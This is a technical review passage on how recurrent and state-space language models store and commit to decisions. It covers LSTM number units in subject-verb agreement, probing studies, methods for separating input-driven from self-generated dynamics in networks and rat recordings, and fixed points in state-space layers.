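Unlike the classifiers of the previous section, a language model makes a prediction after every word, and some of these predictions depend on a word much further back. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to be plural because "keys" is plural, although the nearest noun is singular. The recurrent state therefore has to retain the subject's number (singular or plural) through "to the cabinet". This makes agreement convenient for studying commitment, because the feature has only two values and the researcher knows which word sets it and which word has to match it.

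Jeffrey Elman's very simple recurrent networks of 1991 already predicted a plural verb after "Boys who Fred chases", according to *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024). Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg's *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) made subject-verb agreement a standard test for LSTMs. The researcher gives the model a sentence up to the verb and compares the probabilities of two verb forms, such as "are" and "is". The model passes if the correct form is more probable. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that LSTMs trained only to predict the next word had an error rate of 6.78% on Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences. Networks trained directly on grammatical targets did better, and the gap widened with the number of misleading nouns between subject and verb.

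We call such a noun a distractor because the linguists' term, "attractor", has an unrelated meaning in dynamical systems.

### Two units that carry number

The two main studies of how an LSTM fixes the form of a coming word used the same English model, which Gulordava and colleagues released in 2018. It has two layers of 650 units. Each unit consists of one entry in the cell state, its gates, and the corresponding entry in the hidden state. The model was trained on Wikipedia text and had no specific training on agreement.

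Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, wrote sentence templates that independently varied whether the subject and the distractor were singular or plural, with 600 sentences per condition. They then reran the test with each of the 1,300 units in turn fixed at zero activation. Removing a unit consistently brought accuracy close to chance when a distractor disagreed with the subject for only two units, both in the second layer. Removing unit 776 hurt accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 only when it was singular. The table shows some of the accuracies in per cent, with a dash where the loss was below 10%.

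| Sentence up to the verb | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
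| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |

These two units keep the number through their gates. At a singular subject, the forget gate of unit 988 closes and clears the old content, while the input gate opens and lets in a strongly negative value. Over the following words the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so by the LSTM's update rule the cell value hardly changes, even at "cars". Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. However, the input gate did not close completely on the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

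The stored value affects the prediction only when the output gate opens, just before the verb. The difference between the scores of the two verb forms at that point is

$$z_{\text{are}} - z_{\text{is}} = \sum_u \left(D_{\text{are},u} - D_{\text{is},u}\right) h_{t,u} + b_{\text{are}} - b_{\text{is}}, \qquad h_{t,u} = o_{t,u}\tanh(c_{t,u})$$

where $u$ runs over the units of the second layer, $D$ is the output matrix and $b$ holds one constant per word. For a plural subject, the cell value of unit 776 is negative, and so are its weights to plural verbs, so their product raises the score of "are". As long as $o_{t,u}$ is near zero, the unit contributes almost nothing to any word, whatever its cell contains.

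The gates must stay in position until the verb arrives. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units whose activity predicts how deeply a word is embedded in the sentence. One of these, unit 1150, is active from the subject to its verb and drops abruptly afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb intervenes. Its connections to the forget gates of both number units are exceptionally positive and those to their input gates exceptionally negative, so its activity holds the forget gates open and the input gates shut. Removing the whole group of such syntax units lowered accuracy in most of the tests with a distractor. How long the number lasts therefore depends on the structure of the sentence, whereas in the line attractor of the sentiment classifiers a displacement persists because of the eigenvalues at rest.

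### When the stored number is right and the verb is wrong

The model still gets agreement right in short sentences when either unit is removed, because other units also encode number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the subject's number from the rest of the network when the subject appeared, then applied it to later words in sentences with a distractor noun of the opposite number. The probe worked up to the word before the distractor. At the distractor, its score (the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell to about 0, so it gave the wrong number nearly every time. These other units had switched to the number of the most recent noun. Ten of them have clearly different weights to singular and plural verbs, so they also contribute to the sum above.

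The verb form thus depends on the combined influence of several units, some of which may be tracking the wrong noun. Lakretz and colleagues observed that the two long-range units almost always held the correct number, even in sentences where the model preferred the wrong verb. They suspected interference from the short-range units but left this for later work. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) had similarly found that the states of a network trained to restore missing Basque suffixes largely contained the information needed for the right suffix, even when the network produced a wrong one. However, that network read sentences in both directions, so the result provides little evidence about when a model fixes the form.

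A decoder reading unit 776 or 988 would therefore detect read-out commitment to the number at the subject, but the model would sometimes not go on to prefer that form. The ablations held the unit at zero for the entire sentence, so they show that the units matter but not when.

### Probes at every word

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had studied timing a year earlier, without singling out individual units. They took sentences in which exactly five words separate subject and verb and trained probes to predict the verb's number from the model's states and gates. Averaged over all words, a probe on the second layer's cell state was right 91% of the time in sentences where the model went on to prefer the correct verb, and 65% of the time where it did not. A probe on the first layer's cell state was right 76% and 58% of the time.

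They then trained a separate probe for each position and tested it at all the others. If the model stores number in the same way throughout, a probe trained at one word should work at the next. The test sentences had the subject at position 0, a distractor at position 3 and the verb at position 6. In correctly handled sentences, the probes trained between subject and verb were largely interchangeable, and the one from position 4 worked best across the sentence. Probes trained at the subject or the verb transferred poorly. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the model encodes number in at least two ways, one short-lived around the subject and the other more stable over the words that follow. A researcher who trains a probe only at the subject could therefore wrongly conclude that, two words later, the model no longer stores the number.

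In the sentences the model handled incorrectly, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the word after it, before any distractor had appeared, than in the sentences it handled correctly. After the distractor, their accuracy fell below chance. With only two possible answers, this means the probes were still detecting something, most likely the number of the distractor, although Giulianelli and colleagues describe the result as a complete loss of the information. Detecting the distractor's number would fit the switch that Lakretz and colleagues saw in the short-range units.

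The two studies disagree somewhat about where errors begin. Giulianelli and colleagues attribute them to the model storing the number badly at the subject, while the other study attributes them to the wrong units having more influence at the verb, even though the number was stored well. Giulianelli and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia and the other study used templates with simple, frequent words, so each explanation could be right for the sentences tested.

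### Correcting the state at the subject

Giulianelli and colleagues tested their account by changing the state. They stopped the model after the subject, applied the probes to the hidden and cell states of both layers, and measured how far the prediction was from the correct number. They then moved each state a small step in the direction that reduced this error,

$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}, \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

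and likewise for $c$, and let the model read the rest of the sentence. $E$ is the probe's error. The researcher has to supply the correct answer, so this is a test of what the state does rather than a way to repair the model.

The test set had 41 natural sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, with the same grammar but random words.

| Sentences | Correct without the change | Correct with the change |
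|---|---|---|
| Natural | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense | 70.7% | 75.6% |

Giulianelli and colleagues call the effect very large. These percentages correspond to three more correct sentences out of 41 and 18 more out of 369. The nonsense sentences make the result more convincing because the model cannot rely on familiar word combinations in them. Probes also remained more accurate for the rest of the sentence, including probes on the gates, which the researchers had not modified.

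So the state at the subject influences a verb six words later, and the directions that the probes found are among those the model uses. Most of the errors remained, though, which may be because they arise later, at the distractor or the verb, or only because the step was too small. Making the same correction separately at each position, with steps of the same size, would help to distinguish these explanations.

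### Having a number before having a word

One of Giulianelli and colleagues' examples shows that a model can favour one form of a verb even when the verb itself is unlikely to come next. After the model reads "An official estimate issued in 2003", its log-probabilities for "suggests" and "suggest" are −5.753 and −5.698 before the correction, and −5.691 and −6.436 after it. If these are natural logarithms, the singular goes from slightly less likely than the plural to about twice as likely, but its own probability stays at about 0.3%. Almost all the probability is still on other words, and the correction has changed which form "suggest" would take if it came next.

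A number unit works in the same way. It raises the scores of plural verbs in general, while the choice between "are", "greet" and "know" depends on other parts of the state. The next word may not be a verb that shows number. "The keys to the cabinet" can continue with "in the hall", or with "opened", which has the same form for singular and plural. The LSTM keeps the number until a suitable verb comes up, and selects a word only then, in the step that turns the current state into probabilities.

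The model can thus reach read-out commitment to the number at the subject, many words before it reaches read-out commitment to the verb. Scoring only "is" and "are", as Zhang and colleagues scored only yes and no, will not separate these two events, because one form can stay ahead of the other while both are improbable. The researchers, not the model, also supplied the words between the subject and the verb in these experiments, which fixed the verb's position in advance.

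If every sentence must follow the template "The boy near the ... greets", the second word fixes the correct number for the verb. In ordinary English it doesn't, because "The key" can continue as "The key and the lock are". Even within the template, the model can still lose the number when it reads the distractor noun, so its hidden state at the subject does not yet settle the verb's form.

The same English LSTM has a default built into its weights, choosing the singular verb unless it has evidence for the plural. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) divided each verb form's score into the part that comes from the subject and the part that comes from elsewhere. With only the subject's part, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular distractor rose from 92% to 100%. With only the part from the constant terms in the gates, the model chose the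 singular almost every time, scoring 98.8% on singular subjects with a plural distractor and 0% on the reverse case. This default would also explain why removing unit 776 hurts even when both nouns are plural, while removing unit 988 makes little difference when both are singular. The default does not follow from frequency, since the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common in the training text.

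When the output is a default, the question of at which word the model commits may have no good answer. A decoder could give "singular" from the start of the sentence to the end. By the definition, the model would then have committed before the subject, when it had no information yet about this sentence.

### Repetitions on other networks

The English LSTM is outdated and tiny by current standards, but the central finding also held in other LSTMs. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) examined 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. For plural subjects with a singular distractor, removing fewer than four units reduced every network's accuracy to chance, and removing more reduced it further, with the networks favouring the singular. In 19 of the 20, the most important unit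 had the same gate pattern as in English. In seven of those 19, that unit encoded both numbers, with negative values for singular and positive values for plural. The networks also had a few units that did the same for gender.

With so few units, the network should have trouble storing two grammatical numbers at once. In "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", the long-range units are already storing the number of "boys" when the network reads "father". The Italian model did handle the outer verb but fail on the inner one, with accuracy below chance. Italian speakers also made more mistakes on the inner verb but stayed above chance.

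A single unit can nevertheless hold more than one number. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, trained six types of recurrent network on an artificial language with nested subjects and verbs. In one small LSTM, a single unit carried the numbers of up to three nouns. Its activity differed clearly between singular and plural versions of a noun one step before the matching verb. Between the noun and that step, the difference persisted but was much smaller. When this unit appears to commit therefore depends on how small a difference the decoder can detect. With 12 words instead of two between successive nouns and verbs, the unit no longer kept the first noun's number.

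Later work on agreement has mostly concerned transformers. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, searched seven of them for the 1% of units most responsive to each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Removing these units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. That average covers much besides agreement, but it is far smaller than the LSTM's fall from 92% to 48% after the loss of one unit in 1,300. A transformer also has less need to carry the subject's number along, because it can look the number up when the verb is due. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) found an attention head in a Gemma model that writes the number, along a single direction, into the residual stream at the position where the model predicts the verb.

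No study appears to have repeated the number-unit or time-step experiments on Mamba or any other state-space model, and the LSTM's mechanism would not carry over unchanged. Unit 1150 can control the number units in its own layer because an LSTM's gates depend on the previous hidden state, whereas Mamba's step size depends only on the layer's current input. To preserve the stored number, that step size would have to stay near zero throughout "to the cabinet", but it would have to be larger when "cabinet" is the subject and its number should replace the stored one. The layer's input would therefore have to distinguish the two cases, using information from the layers below or from the short convolution over the last few tokens.

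## Can the push of new tokens be separated from the network's own dynamics?

When an LSTM reads the subject of a sentence, the incoming word determines the state of its number unit. After that, the unit's previous state determines it. Neuroscientists have proposed a similar sequence for decisions in the brain, in which the state of a group of neurons follows the incoming evidence until commitment, and then the group's own dynamics hold the choice. If language models worked this way, a researcher could look for the token at which the state stops following the text, without first training a probe to read the answer.

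To do this, the researcher has to divide each change of the state into two parts. With $F$ for the update as before,

$$h_t - h_{t-1} = \underbrace{F(h_{t-1}, 0) - h_{t-1}}_{\text{self-generated}} + \underbrace{F(h_{t-1}, x_t) - F(h_{t-1}, 0)}_{\text{input-driven}}$$

The self-generated part of a hidden-state change is the change that would happen without any input, and the input-driven part is the rest. The fixed points at zero input are the states where the self-generated part is zero.

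### Rats that compare clicks

*Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of new input from the neurons' own dynamics in recordings from rats. Each rat kept its head still while loudspeakers on its left and right played randomly timed clicks for 0.2 to 1 second. It then received water if it turned to the side with more clicks. Probes recorded about 300 neurons at a time in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper region connected to it. The two effects can be told apart because the recordings contain both moments with a click and gaps without one.

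Luo and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate $F$ from the neurons' activity, and found that a two-dimensional state was enough. Early in a trial, the clicks moved this state much faster than its own dynamics did. Later the dynamics moved it faster than the clicks did, and the state turned in a direction largely perpendicular to the earlier one. When they restricted the model to earlier theories of decision-making, including line attractors of the kind found in sentiment classifiers, it matched the recordings less well.

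To estimate when the switch happened in each trial, Luo and colleagues fitted a simpler model to the clicks, the neurons' activity and the rats' choices. In this model, a variable $z$ accumulates clicks and noise until it reaches an upper or lower bound, and then stays there. When $z$ reaches a bound, each neuron's activity starts to depend on $z$ with a different weight. They could detect a commitment time in 34.7% of trials. This time varied widely and sometimes came a second or more before the rat moved.

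If the rat has committed, later clicks should not affect its choice. Luo and colleagues checked this in 9,397 trials in which the estimated commitment time lay at least 0.2 seconds from both ends of the click sequence. Clicks before that time influenced the choice, and the influence of later clicks dropped abruptly to zero. Because this result concerns the effect of later input, it is evidence for something close to irreversible commitment. But it covers only the clicks the rats heard, averaged over many trials, and a long burst from the other side might still have changed a choice. The model found no commitment time in the other two thirds of trials, and the rats were less accurate in those trials.

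### Fitting a matrix to the states

A linear model is the simplest way to estimate the two parts from data:

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B u_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $u_t$ is the input that arrives between $h_t$ and $h_{t+1}$. The matrix $A$ describes the self-generated dynamics and $B$ the effect of the input.

Plain dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) ignores the inputs. It uses least squares to find the matrix $A$ that best maps each state to the next. For example, in the one-number system $h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} + x_t$, starting from zero, five inputs of 1 give the states 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 and 4.10, and the best single factor from one state to the next is 1.28. Because this factor includes the effect of the inputs, it implies that perturbations grow by 28% per step, when they actually shrink by 10%.

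Koopman theory is the usual justification for describing a nonlinear network with a single matrix. It replaces the state with functions of the state. For example, if $h_{t+1} = h_t^2$ for positive $h$, then $\ln h_{t+1} = 2\ln h_t$, so the logarithm follows a linear rule although $h$ does not. Such a linear description exists for any system, but it may need infinitely many functions. DMD approximates it with a finite number.

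Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, applied a variant of DMD to a GRU that classifies IMDB film reviews. They fitted one matrix to its hidden states on 64 reviews, without using the words themselves. Four of the matrix's eigenvalues had magnitudes above 0.99, and a displacement along their eigenvectors takes roughly 800 tokens or more to shrink to 1% of its original size. Two of these eigenvectors responded to positive words such as "amazing" and the other two to negative words such as "mess". An eigenvector with a shorter memory responded to phrases such as "not bad".

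Naiman and Azencot conclude that the GRU's states are drawn to a region with more dimensions than the single line that Maheswaranathan and colleagues described, but the bias of plain DMD could also explain this result. A review that praises the acting in one sentence will often praise the plot in the next, and such runs of similar words can raise the eigenvalues just as the five equal inputs did above. The fitted matrix also reproduced more than 99% of the GRU's labels on the test set, but it predicts each state from the true state one step earlier. If the state barely moves in one step, the predicted label will nearly always match the GRU's.

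### Recovering the part of the state that nobody recorded

For the one-number system, the remedy is to include the input in the regression. This is DMD with control, and it returns exactly 0.9 for $A$ and 1 for $B$. It fails, however, if the researcher observes only part of the state. Suppose that the state has two entries, $p$ and $q$, and that only $p$ is in the data:

$$q_{t+1} = 0.9\,q_t + u_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = 0.5\,p_t + q_t$$

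The true eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5. Each input reaches $q$ immediately and $p$ one step later. If the inputs are independent random numbers with mean zero, regressing $p_{t+1}$ on $p_t$ and $u_t$ gives a coefficient of 0.966 for $p_t$ and zero for $u_t$, and more data does not correct this. The input seems to have no effect, although it causes all the movement. The estimated memory length is about 28 steps, while the true value for the slower mode is 9.5.

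Subspace identification gets round this by using the past to stand in for the missing entries. In this example,

$$p_{t+1} = 1.4\,p_t - 0.45\,p_{t-1} + u_{t-1}$$

so one extra step of history is enough to predict $p$ perfectly. The solutions of $\lambda^2 = 1.4\lambda - 0.45$ are 0.9 and 0.5, the true eigenvalues. In larger systems, the method collects several past observations and inputs and looks for the few combinations of them that best predict the next several observations, after removing the effect of the inputs that arrive in the meantime. These combinations serve as an estimate of the full state. The method then fits $A$ and $B$ to the estimated states by least squares. Looking for combinations that predict the future also filters out measurement noise, which does not help to predict anything.

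*InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems by combining subspace identification with DMD. It estimates $A$ and $B$ for both, rotates one state space to match the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining differences. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues tested it on simulated random RNNs with 20 units, using data from only two of the units. The RNNs covered all four combinations of two versions of the internal weights and two of the input weights. The table gives silhouette scores for how well each method separated the two versions in one example.

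| Method | Internal weights | Input weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DMD | 0.60 | – |
| DMD with control | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Subspace identification | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Subspace identification also did best across 100 repetitions. Huang and colleagues then applied it to four rats from the click experiment. After the commitment time, the self-generated dynamics faded more slowly and the input had less effect. A measure of how easily inputs can move the state fell by a median of 48%. DMD with control did not show these changes, probably because the probes record only a small fraction of the neurons involved.

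### What the eigenvalue and the variance shares measure

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (October 2026) uses the same kind of estimator to compare brains, small trained networks and language models. It is a single-author preprint and has not been peer reviewed. It summarises the fit in two ways.

One is the size of the largest eigenvalue of $A$, which sets the longest memory length. The other compares how much of the variance in the next state each source can explain. With $R^2$ for the explained share,

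$$\text{input share} = R^2(h_{t+1} \mid u_t)$$

$$\text{self-generated share} = R^2(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, u_t) - R^2(h_{t+1} \mid u_t)$$

Any variance that both the state and the input could explain therefore counts towards the input.

The term "self-generated" is somewhat misleading. If the one-number system receives independent random inputs with mean zero, the input share is 19% and the self-generated share is 81%, even though the state is entirely a weighted sum of past inputs. The self-generated share measures how much the system carries over from the previous step, including the effects of earlier inputs. A high share therefore does not show that a choice has been made, because the state may still be collecting evidence.

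In simulations with independent input, subspace identification estimated a true eigenvalue of 0.60 as 0.600 or 0.601 at every input strength, while the plain DMD estimate rose from 0.601 to 0.671 as the input became stronger. When the input depended on the state, the subspace estimate became unreliable and could exceed 1. It also failed on a chain of stages that passes a signal along without any loop, giving about 0.5 when all the true eigenvalues were zero.

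In the rat recordings, the largest eigenvalue was about 0.90 before the commitment time and about 0.93 a quarter of a second after it. With 25-millisecond steps, these values would imply that the memory lengthened from about 240 to 340 milliseconds. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* advises against taking the values literally, because the estimate was unreliable on simulated networks when the analysis kept only eight dimensions, as it did for the rats. The eigenvalue rose in 75 of 115 sessions. The rise was larger around the commitment time than after the clicks began, but this difference was uncertain when the analysis treated each rat, rather than each session, as one observation.

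### The same task in recurrent and feedforward networks

A brain and a language model differ in many ways besides recurrent connections, so *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* includes a controlled comparison of small networks trained on a simulated version of the click task. Three architectures were recurrent (a plain RNN, a GRU and an LSTM). The other three (a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network and a small transformer) were feedforward; they compute each output from a window of inputs without carrying a state forward. Each run used six networks of each kind with different random starting weights, for a total of 18 recurrent and 18 feedforward networks. The author fixed the design and the measure in advance, and repeated the experiment with a second set of networks.

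In one version of the task, the clicks continued until the end of the trial. In the other, a silent delay followed the clicks before the network had to answer. The commitment time was the first step at which the network's probability for one choice passed 0.9 and then stayed above 0.5 until the end. This is read-out commitment, with the network's own output as the decoder. The author then estimated the largest eigenvalue over the eight steps before this time and the eight steps starting at it, and compared the change between the two families.

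Each $p$-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two families did not really differ. The last three rows use stricter comparisons. An ideal observer is a calculation that uses the clicks as well as possible, so its commitment time is the same for every network.

| | Clicks until the end | Delay after the clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first set | 94.3–94.9% | 92.6–93.2% |
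| Larger rise in recurrent networks, first set | $p = 0.013$ | $p = 0.00013$ |
| Same, at the ideal observer's commitment time | $p = 0.21$ | $p = 0.0026$ |
| Same, second set of networks | $p = 0.13$ | $p = 0.00006$ |
| Recurrent architectures above all feedforward ones | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the delayed task, the median change was between +0.008 and +0.116 for the recurrent architectures and between −0.017 and +0.003 for the feedforward ones. The difference makes sense, because a recurrent network must keep its choice in its state during the delay, while a feedforward network still has the clicks in its window. With only three architectures per family, however, one of the 20 possible orderings would produce this perfect separation by chance, so even this result gives only $p = 0.05$ at the level of architectures.

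The result for the task without a delay is weak. The difference between the families came mainly from the two extremes, the LSTM and the transformer. The convolutional network's eigenvalue rose by 0.044, more than in two of the three recurrent architectures. The difference was also no longer significant when measured at the ideal observer's commitment time, so it depends on how one defines the moment of commitment. While evidence is still arriving, a rising eigenvalue is therefore a poor sign that a recurrent state is holding a choice. Reading text is more like this task than the delayed one, because new tokens keep arriving until the answer begins.

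The control also does not test whether the eigenvalue could locate a decision. Each commitment time was determined from the network's output, and only then was the eigenvalue checked for a change. Using the eigenvalue as a detector would require predicting the commitment time from the eigenvalue alone and checking the prediction on new trials. With eight steps on each side and many trials pooled into one fit, the method would at best give a typical time for a group of trials.

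### Kick zones

In the studies so far, a network's self-generated dynamics preserve a choice. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* that these dynamics can also carry out a change. A hidden Markov model is a random process with a few internal states. At each step it may jump to another state, and it emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on its current state. Torre and colleagues gave RNNs only random noise as input and trained them to emit three symbols with the same statistics as such a process.

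Without noise, the trained networks always converged to a single fixed point. With noise, the state moved around closed orbits. It lingered in some regions, each with its own output probabilities, and moved quickly between them. A map of fixed points at zero input would therefore not show that the network has several output regimes, or periods in which it favours different symbols.

Torre and colleagues divided the state space by residency time, the average number of steps until the most likely symbol changes. "Clusters" have residency times of more than 8 steps, and "transitions" have residency times of fewer than 2. Small "kick zones", with 2 to 8 steps, lie between them. Nearly all small displacements fade within a cluster, but a kick zone has a few unstable directions, so a little noise there can push the state toward the next cluster.

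To see where the outcome becomes fixed, they restarted a network many times from the same state with different noise. Trajectories that started in a cluster spread out, and some crossed the kick zone while others turned back. Trajectories that started during a transition followed nearly the same path to the next cluster, regardless of the noise. This is close to a direct test of whether commitment is irreversible under noise of a given strength. The point of no return is where the state leaves the kick zone, but it applies only to the next switch, because later noise will trigger another one.

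In a network trained on a process with two states, Torre and colleagues traced the switches to six "kick neurons", three for each direction. The input to these neurons stays well below their activation threshold when the state is in a cluster and close to it when the state is in the kick zone. Silencing the neurons kept the state in its cluster, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one. Changing the noise received by neurons outside this circuit left the switching intact. These interventions establish what causes a switch, which could not be determined from the eigenvalues in the click experiments.

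The variance shares can also understate how much inputs matter in kick zones. A tiny input there can determine which symbols the network emits for many steps, while a larger input in a cluster may have no lasting effect. The large movement after the kick is mostly self-generated, so it would raise the self-generated share even though the noise determined whether the movement happened.

### What is missing for language models

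None of these studies tested a recurrent or state-space language model. Naiman and Azencot's GRU reads text but gives one label per review. Torre and colleagues' RNNs produce sequences, but they do so from noise and use only three symbols. Huang and colleagues analysed rats and RNNs trained to reach for targets or to follow a smell to its source. The networks in the matched control learned to compare clicks.

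*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* includes five language models, but all are transformers, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Over the last 12 tokens of short factual statements, the input share was between 0.48 and 0.56 and the self-generated share between 0.26 and 0.33. In one part of the rat brain, the values were 0.10 and 0.73. This contrast depends heavily on how the analyst represents the input. Reducing the token vectors from eight dimensions to two lowered the input share in the two models re-examined from nearly 0.6 to about 0.2, making the self-generated share the larger one. The paper found no significant rise in the eigenvalue when the models generated their answers, but the uncertainty intervals were 0.5 to 2.9 wide, too wide to detect a rise of 0.016, the median in the rats.

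A recurrent language model would pose two further problems. When it generates text, each token it reads depends on its own earlier state. If the input were exactly $u_t = K h_t$ for some matrix $K$, the model of the previous subsections would become

$$h_{t+1} = (A + BK)\,h_t$$

and no amount of data could separate $A$ from $BK$. In one dimension, a total of 0.9 could come from a memory of 0.9 with no feedback, or from a memory of 0.6 with feedback that adds 0.3. Drawing tokens at random loosens the connection between state and input but does not remove it. A researcher can avoid the problem by having the model read texts that someone else has written, as in the agreement experiments.

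The other problem is that the equation adds the input to the state, whereas gates multiply the state by numbers that depend on the input. Huang and colleagues name this as a limit of their method. Consider a Mamba state entry that keeps 90% of its value at nine tokens out of ten and 5% at the tenth. If the entry's value does not depend on which kind of token comes next, a single fitted factor would be about 0.82, which is wrong for both kinds. If the second half of a text contained fewer of the 5% tokens, the factor would rise there, and the model's own dynamics would seem to have become more persistent after a decision, even though only the mix of tokens had changed.

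Researchers who study a trained network can avoid these limits because they know its weights and can observe its entire state. They can compute $F(h_{t-1}, 0)$ and $F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ directly at every token. The result still depends on what counts as no input, because a zero vector also sets the gates to particular values. Researchers can also restart the model from one saved state with many different continuations, as Torre and colleagues did with noise, and record when the answer stops changing. The split is even simpler in a state-space layer, which computes its decay and its new input as separate terms at every token.

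## What can hold a decision in the state of a state-space model?

A state-space layer updates its state only by multiplying the old state by a decay and adding a write. The decay and the write depend on the layer's input at the current token, not on the state, so researchers can calculate what remains of every earlier token without fitting anything. This simplicity also limits how the layer can hold a decision.

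### Every token's share of the state

Substituting the update $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ into itself repeatedly, starting from $h_0 = 0$, gives

$$h_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \left(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1}\right) B_s x_s$$

The state is a sum with one term per token. Each term is what the layer wrote at token $s$, multiplied by all the decay factors since then. The last token's term has not been decayed yet.

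Take a single state entry that leans positive or negative while the layer reads "superb but slow". With $a_t$ for the decay at each token and $b_t$ for the write, the numbers might be:

| Token | Decay $a_t$ | Write $b_t$ | State after the token | Share of the final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 |
| but | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.6 | −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1 |
| slow | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

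The shares add up to exactly 0.2, the final state. An LSTM has no such exact split because its gates depend on the previous hidden state.

A token also affects the final state through the decay it applies to earlier writes, which its share does not measure. If a researcher sets the write of "but" to zero, the final state becomes 0.3. If the researcher deletes the word, the final state becomes 0.4, because the decay of 0.9 that "but" applied to "superb" disappears too. A different word in the same place could have the same write and a decay of 0.2. Its own share would still be only −0.1, but the share of "superb" would fall to 0.2 and the final state to −0.5, which would flip the verdict.

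Becker, Bowman and colleagues (2025), in *Maximally-Informative Retrieval for State Space Model Generation*, split the sum at a single point in the text. Let $h_c$ be the state after a context that ends at token $\tau$, and $h_q$ the state that the following query would produce on its own. The layer's output is then

$$y_t = C_t \left(A_t \cdots A_{\tau+1}\right) h_c + C_t h_q$$

For a fixed query, the context affects the output only through $h_c$, and the effect is linear, so one can calculate the result of a state swap in a single layer before performing it. Replacing the state of 2.0 after "superb" with −2.0 changes the final state by −4.0 × 0.9 × 0.5 = −1.8, from 0.2 to −1.6. If the decays between the swap and the answer multiply to 0.001, the swap can hardly affect this layer's output, whatever the swapped state contained.

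The split is exact only when the layer's inputs are held fixed. In the first layer, each input comes from the current token and, through the short convolution, the few tokens before it. In the second layer, the input at "slow" already contains information the first layer retained from "superb", so the sum there divides the state among text positions, not individual words. Swapping the first layer's state also changes the second layer's decays and writes. Becker and colleagues used the linear form to choose useful documents for trained Mamba-2 models by adding up the states of separately processed documents with adjustable weights. They acknowledge that the derivation covers one layer, and rely on experiments for the whole model. Without fine-tuning, their method ranked documents about as well as BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. Other researchers have used the unrolled form to block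 the influence of chosen tokens in trained models.

### One fixed point for each repeated token

Suppose that the model reads the same token over and over. In the first layer, the decay $a$ and the write $b$ are then constant for each state entry, and the entry has a single fixed point:

$$h^* = \frac{b}{1-a}, \qquad h_t - h^* = a^t\,(h_0 - h^*)$$

If $|a| < 1$, the state approaches $h^*$ from any starting point. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, the fixed point is 2. Two runs starting at 5 and −5 are 3.5 apart after ten tokens and 0.05 apart after fifty.

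The second layer receives inputs that are still changing, but they settle as the first layer does. Its decays and writes depend continuously on these inputs, so they settle too. Writing $e_t$ for the distance of a second-layer entry from the fixed point that belongs to the settled values $a$ and $b$,

$$e_t = a_t\, e_{t-1} + \left[(a_t - a)\,h^* + (b_t - b)\right]$$

The bracket shrinks to zero, and the decay in front of $e_{t-1}$ eventually stays below a constant less than 1, so $e_t$ shrinks to zero as well. The same argument applies to every later layer. The whole stack therefore approaches a single fixed point for each repeated token, whatever text came before.

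Separate stable points, such as the two at −0.96 and 0.96 in the one-number tanh network, therefore cannot exist inside the stack under constant input. A fixed-point search of the kind that Sussillo and Barak introduced would find one point per token and no map of competing decisions. In real text, the tokens take turns pulling each entry towards their own fixed points, since the update is the same as

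$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + (1 - a_t)\, h^*(x_t)$$

This conclusion is derived from the update rules and is not a published theorem about decisions. In the closest published result, *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) prove that no state-space model with non-negative decays, including Mamba, can determine the parity of arbitrarily long bit strings at finite precision. They show that the model's activations converge on a long string of ones, after which it cannot distinguish an even number of ones from an odd number. But the proof follows one run from the initial state, so it does not establish that runs with different beginnings converge to the same point.

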